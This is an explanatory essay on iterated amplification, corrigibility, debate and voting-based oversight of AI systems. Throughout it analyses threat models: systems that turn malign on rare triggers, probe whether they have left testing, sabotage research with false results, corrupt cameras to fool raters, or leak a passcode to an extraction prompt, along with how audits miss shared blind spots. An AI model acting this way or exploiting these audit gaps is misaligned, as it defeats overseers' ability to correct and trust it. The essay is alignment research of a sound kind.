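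He gives two main reasons for preferring this target. The first is that it should be easy to learn. A system needs only a rough model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to stop when they press the off switch. Predicting that someone would object to a deception is also easier than devising the deception, so a system that can devise one should be able to predict the objection.

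The other reason is that corrigibility should correct its own errors. A system that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would want the mistake corrected. When it helps to build a successor, it will try to make the successor match the overseer's preferences rather than its own. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the path. If a system instead had to share human values exactly, a small error could be enough to make it fail.

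Corrigibility differs from sharing a person's goals. An AI system that had a correct description of someone's long-term values and pursued them effectively might still take control away from that person for now, because it could then expand faster and keep the person safer. Christiano would call such a system aligned but not corrigible. He also thinks its good behaviour would be fragile, since a small difference in values could make the system and the person opponents.

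*The limits of corrigibility* objects that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility still requires a system to work out what people value, and that this matters more as the system's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. The objection applies even to a duty as simple as keeping users informed. An assistant that knows ten thousand relevant facts has to choose a few to mention, and its choice can lead a user to almost any conclusion. A rough model of the user is enough for the assistant to avoid lying, but may not be enough for it to choose those facts fairly.

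Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, told Wilbin in a 2025 interview that training a system to be corrigible while it also pursues a goal such as curing cancer is fragile, because the goal gives the system reasons to resist correction. Harms would make corrigibility the only goal, but still calls this plan "extremely dangerous" and would rather slow AI development down. Christiano's systems would also have no such separate goal, since they are supposed to act on their overseers' current preferences, including the preference to remain in control.

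Christiano acknowledges that a learned habit of accepting correction can fail on unfamiliar inputs, like anything else a system learns. If the habit is mostly intact, people can still correct small errors. But this doesn't protect against a system that behaves well until one particular opportunity arises, so he needs a separate argument for that case.

### From average competence to a worst-case promise

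The argument is an induction, which shows that if one system in the chain (A) satisfies both of Christiano's guarantees, the next one (B) does too.

1. A satisfies both guarantees. It does well on average at the tasks it receives, and it never works against its overseers on any input.
2. Amplify(A) satisfies both guarantees. It succeeds at large tasks because A does well on the average subtask, and combining the copies creates no new aim that could set the team against its overseers.
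3. Amplify(A) trains B on the tasks that arise, and B learns to do well at them on average.
4. Amplify(A) also spends much of its time looking for inputs on which B would turn malign. Whenever it finds one, training corrects B.
5. Since Amplify(A) does well on average at its tasks, it will probably find such an input if one exists. If it searches repeatedly and finds nothing, B probably never turns malign, so B satisfies the control guarantee.
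6. B takes A's place, and the argument starts again.

Step 5 makes B reliable on every input using an overseer, Amplify(A), that only has to be reliable on average. If B drove a car and failed on a tenth of its inputs, it would soon crash. But if Amplify(A) fails on a tenth of its audits, those audits only miss something, and the developers can run more.

If B has a flaw and each audit has a 90 per cent chance of finding it, three independent audits will all miss it with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and ten with probability one in ten billion. But audits by copies of the same system are unlikely to be independent. If all the misses come from a shared blind spot, repeating the audit doesn't help. Suppose instead that the team cannot recognise 5 per cent of flaws, and that each audit finds 94.7 per cent of the others, which still gives an average of 90 per cent. Three audits then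 miss about one flaw in 20, and further audits can't bring that figure below 5 per cent.

Christiano also says that literally asking for an input on which B behaves malignly won't work in step 4, and that finding a version that works is an important research goal. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, the team would have to describe the input instead of producing it, as in relaxed adversarial training.

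### Wei Dai's objections

In an exchange with Christiano, Dai argued that the two guarantees don't imply step 5. The performance guarantee covers only average performance, so Amplify(A) might overlook an obscure malign tendency in B. The control guarantee covers Amplify(A)'s own behaviour, not its ability to detect bad behaviour in another system. Dai therefore thought the induction needed a third guarantee, that the overseer can detect any later system in the chain that violates the control guarantee or has lost the ability to detect such failures itself.

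Christiano replied that finding flaws in B is one of the tasks the performance guarantee covers. This answers part of the objection, because an overseer that usually succeeds at each audit doesn't need to detect every violation on the first attempt. But somebody still has to show that the team can learn to do this task well. Christiano agreed that this is necessary, and said that if the team can't do it and no other method can certify a model as benign, "then we are just screwed anyway". He also granted that Dai's concern might apply to his proposal for verification, in which each trusted model provides the specification for the next.

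Dai then pointed out that a good average doesn't guarantee success in the one case that matters. Suppose that Amplify(A) finds the flaws in 999 out of 1,000 possible versions of B, but always misses the flaw in the version it is training. Its average is excellent, but repeating the audit will never reveal that flaw.

Christiano's answer is that about half of the team's tasks would be audits of the actual current system, rather than of possible versions, so a team that failed all of those audits could average no more than about 50 per cent overall. Dai noted that the system changes during training, so a team could succeed on most versions and still leave a few malign ones. If there are 10,000 versions, a 1 per cent failure rate leaves 100. Christiano replied that developers can freeze a version that looks good and audit it for much longer. Those audits would all be of the same system, so repeated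 failures would lower the average.

This reply rebuts Dai's counterexample as a point about averages, provided that the scores reflect the failures. In Christiano's scheme, the team checks and scores a random sample of the answers that copies of A give during an audit. If it scores only a tenth of them, the bound on regret becomes ten times as large. When a copy makes a mistake that the team can recognise, training can correct it. If the team can't recognise the flaw even when it checks the answer, the failed audit gets a good score and the average stays high, so the reply doesn't solve the problem of the shared blind spot.

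Dai's last objection is that the overseer may not yet have made all the mistakes its regret bound allows. Suppose the bound allows 1,000 more mistakes than the best model in the comparison class makes, and the overseer has made none so far. It could then get the next 1,000 audits wrong without violating the bound, so even a long run of audits that found no flaw would not show that there was none. Christiano proposed running the audit 1,001 times. If the best model always finds the flaw, at least one of those audits must find it too. If the best model finds it only 90 per cent of the time, the developers need 1,112 audits, because the bound then allows failures in a tenth of the audits plus 1,000 more. Christiano expects this to be a tiny fraction of the total cost of training.

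That reply works in the laboratory, where a failed audit does no damage and developers can safely use up the regret. Dai asked what happens if the regret occurs after release, when a change in the inputs causes the systems that learned from people to start failing. New human feedback might arrive far too slowly for AI systems that think much faster than people. The developers would then have to wait and fall behind competitors, or carry on without enough oversight.

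Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could to any learned system, although an unaligned system could get its new training data from the world itself. He hopes to reduce the human's part to very simple questions, or remove it altogether, so that a change in the world hardly affects it. He put the chance of this at more than 50 per cent, assuming the rest of the scheme works. Dai had separately questioned whether an overseer limited to such small questions could learn to understand users and notice ambiguity. Christiano hopes these skills will grow through amplification, so his answer to the objection about regret depends on another unproved part of the scheme.

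### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubts that gradient descent can produce the systems that the induction needs. He expects a system trained to do X to mostly do X but make odd errors on some inputs that look normal, as image classifiers do on some altered photographs. He expects this to be a bigger problem for powerful systems, because they search for unusual actions and so put themselves in unusual situations.

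Christiano answers that developers can train the system on the situations it creates and retrain it as those situations change. Retraining doesn't help with an error that disables retraining, so for that case he relies on a wide safety margin. A system that must copy human judgement exactly has to learn a complicated boundary, and small errors put it on the wrong side. If it only has to avoid irreversible catastrophe, it can stay far from the boundary by refusing many harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. He hopes that such a margin takes little extra capacity and that training can distinguish models that keep to it from models that don't.

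The margin is Christiano's best answer to the odd errors, but its width depends on the task. One critic in the discussion argued that a system doing something as large as preventing a nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, limited part of its work. Many small decisions could go wrong together because they rest on the same mistaken belief. The control guarantee avoids this problem only because it excludes honest mistakes. A wide margin is much more plausible for the narrower promise never to act against the overseers.

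The margin also has to hold on inputs that nobody has tried. Another participant imagined a system that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on being helpful and a well-hidden 1 per cent on checking whether it has left the test environment. Christiano replied that his methods always have to deal with this possibility. They succeed if an audit is much more likely than real use to encounter the conditions that would make the system act, or if inspection can catch the system thinking about those conditions.

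Yudkowsky's second group of objections concerns the start of the chain. He argues that imitating even a person of below-average intelligence for a day, accurately enough to preserve that person's good intentions, would take a very powerful AI system. Developers would therefore need to trust a dangerous system before they had built the scheme meant to make one trustworthy. Christiano replies that the first system can be much less capable and make many mistakes, as long as it doesn't use its abilities for a harmful end.

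That makes the starting point safer but leaves more ability to be gained through amplification. Yudkowsky asks how a team of agents could invent an advanced method of training neural networks if each one knew only arithmetic and had a day to learn algebra. They might do it by blindly following rules that together make up a much smarter program, but none of them would understand that program, so their good intentions would have no influence on it. Christiano agrees that combining trustworthy agents doesn't automatically produce a trustworthy system. He thinks a harmful aim appears only when some process selects for it, and he wants to find ways of combining agents that add ability without adding such a process. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far hard problems can be broken into simpler pieces, and he hopes to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. Yudkowsky thinks the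 approach faces a fundamental obstacle that further insights wouldn't remove.

Yudkowsky also considers deference unnatural for a capable mind. He compares it to believing that 51, which is 3 times 17, is prime. A very intelligent system could in principle hold that belief, but only by keeping it separate from everything else it learned. He thinks almost any detailed way of reasoning leads an agent to act on its own conclusions, so deference that developers teach to a weak system may disappear as the system becomes smarter.

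Christiano says that his plan doesn't rely on deference carrying over from one situation to another. An overseer trains and audits the new system afresh at every round, and he asks only how much larger a model must be to remain corrigible on all inputs while doing its job. He compares the task to breeding animals for docility. Evolution produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes, but there was no breeder trying to prevent that. His answer is fair if the audits work, but if they don't, the developers are relying on deference to carry over from the situations they tested to the ones they missed.

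Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that recursion adds anything. He argues that engineers who don't understand aerodynamics won't get an aeroplane by tying birds together into ever larger platforms, and that those who do understand it can just build the aeroplane. Christiano concedes that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI system directly, though one that needs a lot of computing power, and he calls this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But repetition can reduce the computing power a method needs. A search through every possible game would play perfect Go with unlimited computing power, and AlphaGo Zero needed repeated distillation to play well with a limited amount. Recursion may therefore make a system faster, but it can't provide the missing knowledge of how to combine agents safely. Christiano guessed that this was about half of their disagreement,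 and that the other half was whether anything like gradient descent can achieve a worst-case guarantee.

### Debate as a successor

Some researchers now pursue the same idea through debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person judges which argument is better. Suppose a question breaks into ten parts, each part breaks into ten more, and so on for six levels. An amplified team would have to answer a million questions at the lowest level. Two debaters can follow the branch they disagree on, so the judge has to settle only one of those questions.

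Barnes and Christiano described a weakness of the method in 2020. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the step that fails, and so loses.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this with a debate between two systems. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without finding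 the flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no good choice of probability to challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent, assuming that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A correct argument with 100 fragile steps would also get 37 per cent, so the honest side could lose with it. They regard this as a limit on usefulness rather than safety, since the rules still discourage dishonesty when no stable argument exists. Safety depends more on the assumptions that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that training finds the strategies proven to win.

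Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have shown where such a theorem would fit in an argument about a real system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game. This assumes that training explored enough strategies and that the agent didn't deliberately hold back.
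- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest. This assumes that the rules reward honesty and that the human judges' errors don't systematically favour false answers.
- The agent doesn't become much less honest in use. This assumes that training continues after release and keeps up with changes in the work.
- The setting tolerates some errors. This assumes that serious sabotage would take many false results rather than one.

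The third claim addresses Dai's worry about regret that arises after release by continuing the feedback, although the feedback still has to arrive in time. The fourth replaces the most ambitious step of Christiano's induction. He wanted to show from average success at audits that a system does not turn malign on any input, while Buhl and colleagues accept an agent that is honest on average and limit the damage it can do when it is dishonest. A company that repeats its important experiments could tolerate an occasional false result. The same agent would need a different safety case if it could do irreversible harm with a single action, such as sending the company's model weights to an outside computer.

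## Whether errors grow as amplification is repeated

Christiano's induction needs each amplified team to be at least as trustworthy as its members. But a team makes more decisions than any single copy, so it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose Amplify(A) makes ten decisions to complete a task, each is independently bad 1 per cent of the time, and one bad decision spoils the result. The chance of a bad result is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent.

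If the next system, B, learns by imitating the team, it learns the bad results along with the good ones. A team of B's copies that makes ten such decisions fails 63 per cent of the time, and a team built the same way from the next system succeeds on about one task in 23,000. A lower initial error rate only delays this. If the error rate starts at one in a billion, the chance of failure passes 60 per cent in the ninth round.

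An honest mistake does not always spoil the whole task. A team reviewing a company's spending can usually tolerate one misread invoice. Christiano considered a worse failure, in which a copy works against the team and hides what it has done. He modelled a system with error rate ε as behaving like a trustworthy agent with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε.

The problem is smaller if B learns from rewards instead of imitation. Suppose a harmful action should score −1, and the overseer mistakenly gives it 0 one time in 100. Its average score is still −0.99, so training will discourage it. Christiano therefore thinks reward-based training corrects some errors by itself. This works only if the overseer's mistakes are scattered. If the overseer misjudges one type of harmful action every time, that action's average score is 0 and training never discourages it. He also acknowledges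 that reward-based training may never become perfectly precise, which would leave some errors for amplification to multiply.

### Three copies and a vote

A majority vote is the usual remedy for scattered errors. In 2016 Christiano proposed a version for amplified teams, which he called reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the team adopts the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

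Assume for now that two sound copies always outvote a bad one. The team then fails only if at least two copies are bad. There are three ways for exactly two to be bad, with a total probability of 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three are bad with probability ε³. The chance of failure is therefore

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If ε is 1 per cent, the vote reduces it to 0.03 per cent. A round of amplification with ten decisions then raises it about tenfold, to 0.3 per cent, which is lower than at the start. Another vote and round reduce it to about 0.03 per cent. But if ε starts at 5 per cent, the vote reduces it only to 0.7 per cent, amplification raises it to about 7 per cent, and another vote and round raise it to about 15 per cent.

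The two effects balance when 10(3ε² − 2ε³) = ε, which gives an ε of about 3.4 per cent. Each round makes the system more reliable below that threshold and less reliable above it. A vote among five copies would raise the threshold to about 11 per cent but use more computing power.

In practice, sound copies will not always recognise a bad proposal. The chance that one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε. If the team then chose at random, it would adopt the bad proposal a third of the time, and the error rate would still be about ε. Choosing better than chance lowers the error rate, but it may not lower it enough. If the team adopts the bad proposal in a tenth of these cases, voting reduces the error rate only to about 0.3ε, and amplification then raises it to 3ε. The team would need two layers of voting, with nine copies, to offset one round of amplification.

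### What the vote requires

Copies can outvote a bad answer only if they can agree on a good one. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where each copy picks one of the 100 at random. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, so voting cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

Agreement is harder over a series of decisions. Suppose three copies each have their own plan for reviewing a company's spending, and the team adopts the first step of one plan. The other two copies may not understand that plan well enough to continue it, so the team again depends on a single copy. Christiano responds that the copies have to develop a joint plan that any of them could continue if another failed.

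The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A malign copy that is much more capable than the others can propose actions whose harm they cannot foresee. Even if its own proposal is rejected, it can vote for the worse of the two honest proposals. A team of three is about three times as likely to include a malign copy as a single copy is to be malign, so voting could do more harm than good if abilities are very unequal.

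Finally, copies that spend time criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about the decision itself. Voting therefore costs capability, just as amplification costs reliability. Suppose a round of amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability but multiplies its error rate by R′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ from its capability and divides its error rate by R. Christiano's condition for net progress is

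Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost for each unit regained, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose amplification adds five points of capability and multiplies errors by ten, while a vote lowers capability by one point and divides errors by three. Undoing the loss of reliability takes about 2.1 votes, so the system keeps 2.9 of the five points. If each vote lowered capability by three points, the votes would remove 6.3 points and the system would get weaker with every cycle. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but by no means certain.

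### Inputs on which every copy fails

The formula for three copies assumes that they fail independently. Suppose instead that all three fail together on 0.1 per cent of decisions, and that independent failures bring each copy's total failure rate to 1 per cent. Voting reduces the independent failures to about 0.02 per cent but leaves the shared ones at 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one error in ten decisions is then about 1.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 1 per cent at the start. Without the shared failures, it would be about 0.3 per cent or less.

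Shared failures then become about ten times as common with each round. Whenever a task contains one of these decisions, the team always fails the task, and B learns to fail it every time too. Every copy of B fails on the same 1 per cent or so of tasks, and every copy of the next system fails on about 10 per cent. This growth happens however rare the shared failures are at first. A shared fault that affects one decision in a million would affect about one task in ten after five rounds.

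Rohin Shah pointed out that voting can even make failure more likely on questions where each copy is very likely to fail. If three copies each independently get a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. With an individual error rate of 90 per cent, the majority is wrong 97 per cent of the time.

Christiano treats these inputs as a separate problem and calls the remedy security amplification. It aims to build a team for which harmful inputs are harder to find than for any of its members. One way is to split up long inputs so that no copy reads the whole. For example, an invoice might contain a paragraph that manipulates any copy that reads it. If one copy sees only the amount and another only the account number, no copy reads the paragraph. Very short inputs are also easier to test. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only 10,000 two-character messages,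 so developers could try them all. But an attacker may find pieces that are harmful only when the team combines them. Some documents also make sense only as a whole, which is close to Dai's worry about overseers that handle only small questions.

Shah was also puzzled about which failures voting would fix. If the first system receives such small inputs that it is always corrigible, and amplification preserves corrigibility, the error rate should be zero. If the system sometimes turns against its overseers, particular inputs presumably cause it to, so a vote among copies given the same input would not help.

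Some errors come from the randomness in how language models choose their words, and voting can remove these occasional slips. Voting could also help if ε were the chance that a training run produces a malign system, but the voters would then have to come from separate training runs, because three copies of one trained system are either all malign or all sound. Even separate runs may share a fault if they use the same data and methods.

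### Amplification on five small tasks

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes an early test of whether a system could learn in this way at all, using networks trained on five artificial tasks. In one task, the network received a random rearrangement of 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after the rearrangement was repeated up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 32 repetitions, the team asked where it would be after 16, then where an item starting from there would be after another 16. Other tasks included finding the shortest route through a graph of 64 points.

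A hand-written program replaced the person who splits up questions and combines the answers. A second network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers had to call the program itself only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Training by amplification was almost as fast as ordinary training, although each question took about twice as much computation.

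Errors did compound. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than the single network had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from the network to produce one correct answer itself. The losses were small enough that the network still learned to handle 32 to 63 repetitions, which is five levels deep. The design limited these losses by having the program return a question mark when the network's answers were inconsistent, and by making the tasks harder only after the network reached 85 per cent accuracy on its training data.

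The experiment showed that a network can learn from a training signal built by copies of itself, without anyone supplying the answers to the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues stress that it does not show whether people can split up real tasks. It also tested only unintentional errors. A loss of accuracy that hardly matters over five levels could matter a great deal over twenty.

### A million steps without an error

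*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting over a much longer chain of decisions. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks require 1,048,575. When leading models were asked for the whole solution in earlier tests, they almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

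Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap language model from OpenAI, for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The model made an error in roughly one step in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of completing the puzzle without correction would be less than 1 in 10^450.

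MAKER corrected errors by asking for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To see why this works, suppose there is one wrong answer and that each vote is right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped version. Every winning sequence has one such partner, so the right answer wins with probability

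1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, or about one expected error in the whole puzzle. A lead of three, which MAKER used, leaves about one in a billion per step, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of any error in the puzzle. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about another thousand, so a lead of five would be enough for a trillion steps. But if p is below a half, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

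MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, but the errors it corrected were not independent. If they had been, at most one or two steps would have had two wrong answers in the first two votes. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding overlong and badly formatted answers and prompting the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

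A preliminary test had not revealed the problem. In two runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step failed both times. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with up to three shared failures per 10,000 steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

MAKER is good evidence that voting can stop errors from compounding over a very long task, but it covers only part of Christiano's scheme. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the system did not have to work out how to split up the problem, and it never trained a new model on the results. Each step also had exactly one right answer, and votes counted together only if they matched exactly. Larger steps make such matches rare. The formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that, with the same error rate, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by more than 10,000.

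### Votes on answers that can differ

Most work that people would want an overseer to judge has many acceptable answers. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, August 2026) tests a method that does not need the answers to match. One model writes an answer, and several copies of a checking model vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

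In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. In the other, a customer-service assistant running on GPT-3.5 Turbo received a message designed to extract a secret passcode, and revealed it 11 times out of 50. When an answer needed approval from four of six checkers, the failure rate fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent in the maths test and from 22 to 3.2 per cent in the passcode test. With the checkers, the maths test cost about 6.6 times as much.

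More checkers should reduce the rates further, but how fast depends on the bad answers that are hardest to spot. A simple forecast that assumed all bad answers were equally easy to catch put the cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate at 50 times the unchecked cost for the maths problem and 41 times for the passcode. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, the figures rose to 109 and 160, because the bad answers most likely to be approved are the ones that survive. Even these forecasts are extrapolated from at most 100 answers sampled for a single prompt in each test, so they could easily miss a rare bad answer that checkers tend to approve.

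Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made as low as desired if some safe answer is more likely to win approval than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when there are enormously many possible answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and each checker approves bad answers 99 per cent of the time and good answers 95 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous approval from 100 checkers would reject more than 99 per cent of the good answers but only 63 per cent of the bad ones. The failure rate among accepted answers would rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

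### How well models judge research

Whether voting helps therefore depends on how well the copies recognise good work and on whether they make the same mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, a kind of work that Christiano's overseers might have to judge. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

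The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 41 per cent. The test had so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing. All the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Other researchers would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Human agreement was 83 per cent in a more direct comparison, which covered only 50 of the pairs.

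If a weak judge's errors were independent, a majority vote could make it reliable. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would need about 130 votes for the majority to be right 99 per cent of the time, and one that is right 77 per cent of the time would need about 15. But the models' errors were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities they gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

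Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same test as its overall 60 per cent, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Taking the majority of three votes from a judge that is right a quarter of the time would give the right answer only about 16 per cent of the time, even if the votes were independent.

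The human results also bear on Christiano's plan to have copies talk before they vote. The researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards, so discussion by itself did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, at 68 per cent. A team might therefore do better to act on its confident judgements and investigate the others further, if its confidence is as informative as the researchers' was.

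The researchers judged each proposal in about ten minutes, including discussion, and the models judged them without discussion. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A full amplified team would have far more time, and Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, but no other model consistently benefited from this. The labels also record which proposals the researchers preferred, which may not be the ones that would have led to better research.

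An audit in Christiano's scheme is a search for a flaw, which models seem to do better than choosing between ideas. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) pairs experiment designs from published papers with slightly altered versions that contain a methodological flaw. Models had to identify the sound version whichever of the two came first. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, scored 77.9 per cent on these 1,858 pairs. A human check suggested that only about 86 per cent of the pairs were valid, so some of the models' apparent errors may be faults in the test.

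This is encouraging for Christiano, but the models also tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional than the sound ones. A system trained to win these models' approval could learn to make its bad proposals look the same way. Results also vary with the kind of judgement. *LigBench* (2026) reports strong agreement between a model and several PhD-level researchers on 100 pairs of research ideas.

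Amplification also needs copies that do each part of a task well, even when no program can score the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. So a high benchmark score doesn't establish that copies of a model could handle the open-ended parts of an audit.

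## Whether the worst case is the right standard

If developers cannot yet rely on models to audit their successors, they may doubt whether a guarantee about every input is worth pursuing. Researchers disagree about this partly because they use "worst case" to mean two different things.

### Inputs and unknown facts

The worst-case standard over inputs requires that a finished system not fail on any input, which is the strongest of the four forms of promise. The worst-case standard over facts applies to a training method. Nobody knows exactly what neural networks learn, how they generalise or how this changes as they grow. Let w be one possible set of answers to these questions, and let M_w be the system the method would produce if w were true. The method meets the standard over facts if M_w is acceptable for every plausible w.

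A method can meet one standard and not the other. Red teaming might produce a payment system that doesn't fail on any input, but only because networks happen to generalise well from the attacks they see in training. In the low-stakes setting, developers accept some failures on particular inputs but may still want a training objective that works whatever networks learn. A verified gate that caps every payment meets both standards for the failure it covers, because its proof holds for every input and doesn't depend on what the network learned.

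Christiano argues for the worst case over facts in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls a system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method that can compete with unsafe ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. Even an improbable story counts as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything people know about the world.

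Christiano's research alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story of how it could fail. One such method uses a system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In his story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see, then uses that influence to make the cameras show a false scene that the raters like. He did not know whether or when this would happen, but he found it plausible enough to keep looking for a better method.

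Christiano tells a similar story about iterated amplification. Gradient descent searches through a huge number of models of the physical world and finds one that predicts the videos. That model also predicts events the cameras don't capture, such as what code a computer is running. He could see no way to split that search into questions for copies of the system, so the amplified team can't find out what the model implies about those hidden events. A plan could then corrupt the cameras through computers that nobody is watching, and the team would approve it.

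Christiano next considered searching only for models that people can understand. He imagined a network that simulated the world atom by atom and read its data straight off the simulation, without learning how atoms relate to anything people care about. Such a network turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But a network with a coarser, still alien model seemed possible, so the method needed more work.

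He gives reasons why such a demanding standard might make research easier. A single failure story can rule out a method, whereas finding out how the method behaves in practice may take years. Researchers can work with simple, extreme cases. And a method that survives doesn't depend on a correct guess about what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a method with no known failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple cases that showed why the problem was hard.

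Even success would not prove that a method is safe. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a story in which the method goes wrong. He also wanted experiments to settle questions such as whether a safe method needs 1.01 or 101 times the resources of an unsafe one. Considering the worst case over facts therefore helps researchers choose directions, but it does not give users a guarantee they could rely on.

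Many readers object that the networks in these stories are unrealistically simple. Christiano replies that he has seen no alignment method that needs a network to be complicated. A messier network is more likely to contain some part with a desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. This is a good reply for methods that must check the whole network. It is less convincing to someone who expects helpful facts about today's networks to remain true, because the worst-case standard rules out relying on them.

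### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes several reasons for worst-case thinking that people often confuse. One is that an opponent is looking for weaknesses. If ten people check the plans of a hostile and very capable AI system, it can search for a harmful plan that all ten will miss. Because the system isn't choosing at random, this is a danger even if only one plan in a billion would fool them. This is the main argument for considering the worst case over inputs.

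The situation is different when most of the systems that training could produce are bad but nobody is deliberately choosing a bad one. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training has more ways to produce a deceptive system than a reliably aligned one. This is an argument about odds, since gradient descent doesn't deliberately select for deception. If half the systems that training might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting one, but an opponent who could choose the system would always pick a bad one.

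Researchers may also assume the worst to get a general solution. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper could read every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a system that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers working on relaxed adversarial training sometimes assume they have no tools for inspecting a model, because they want a method that doesn't need any. Christiano's worst case over facts has much the same rationale.

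Another reason is that effort may do most good where disaster is about as likely as not. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same progress reduces the chance of disaster about 25 times as much at 50 per cent. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should prepare for better ones. The calculation leaves out how many people already work on each case and how hard progress is there.

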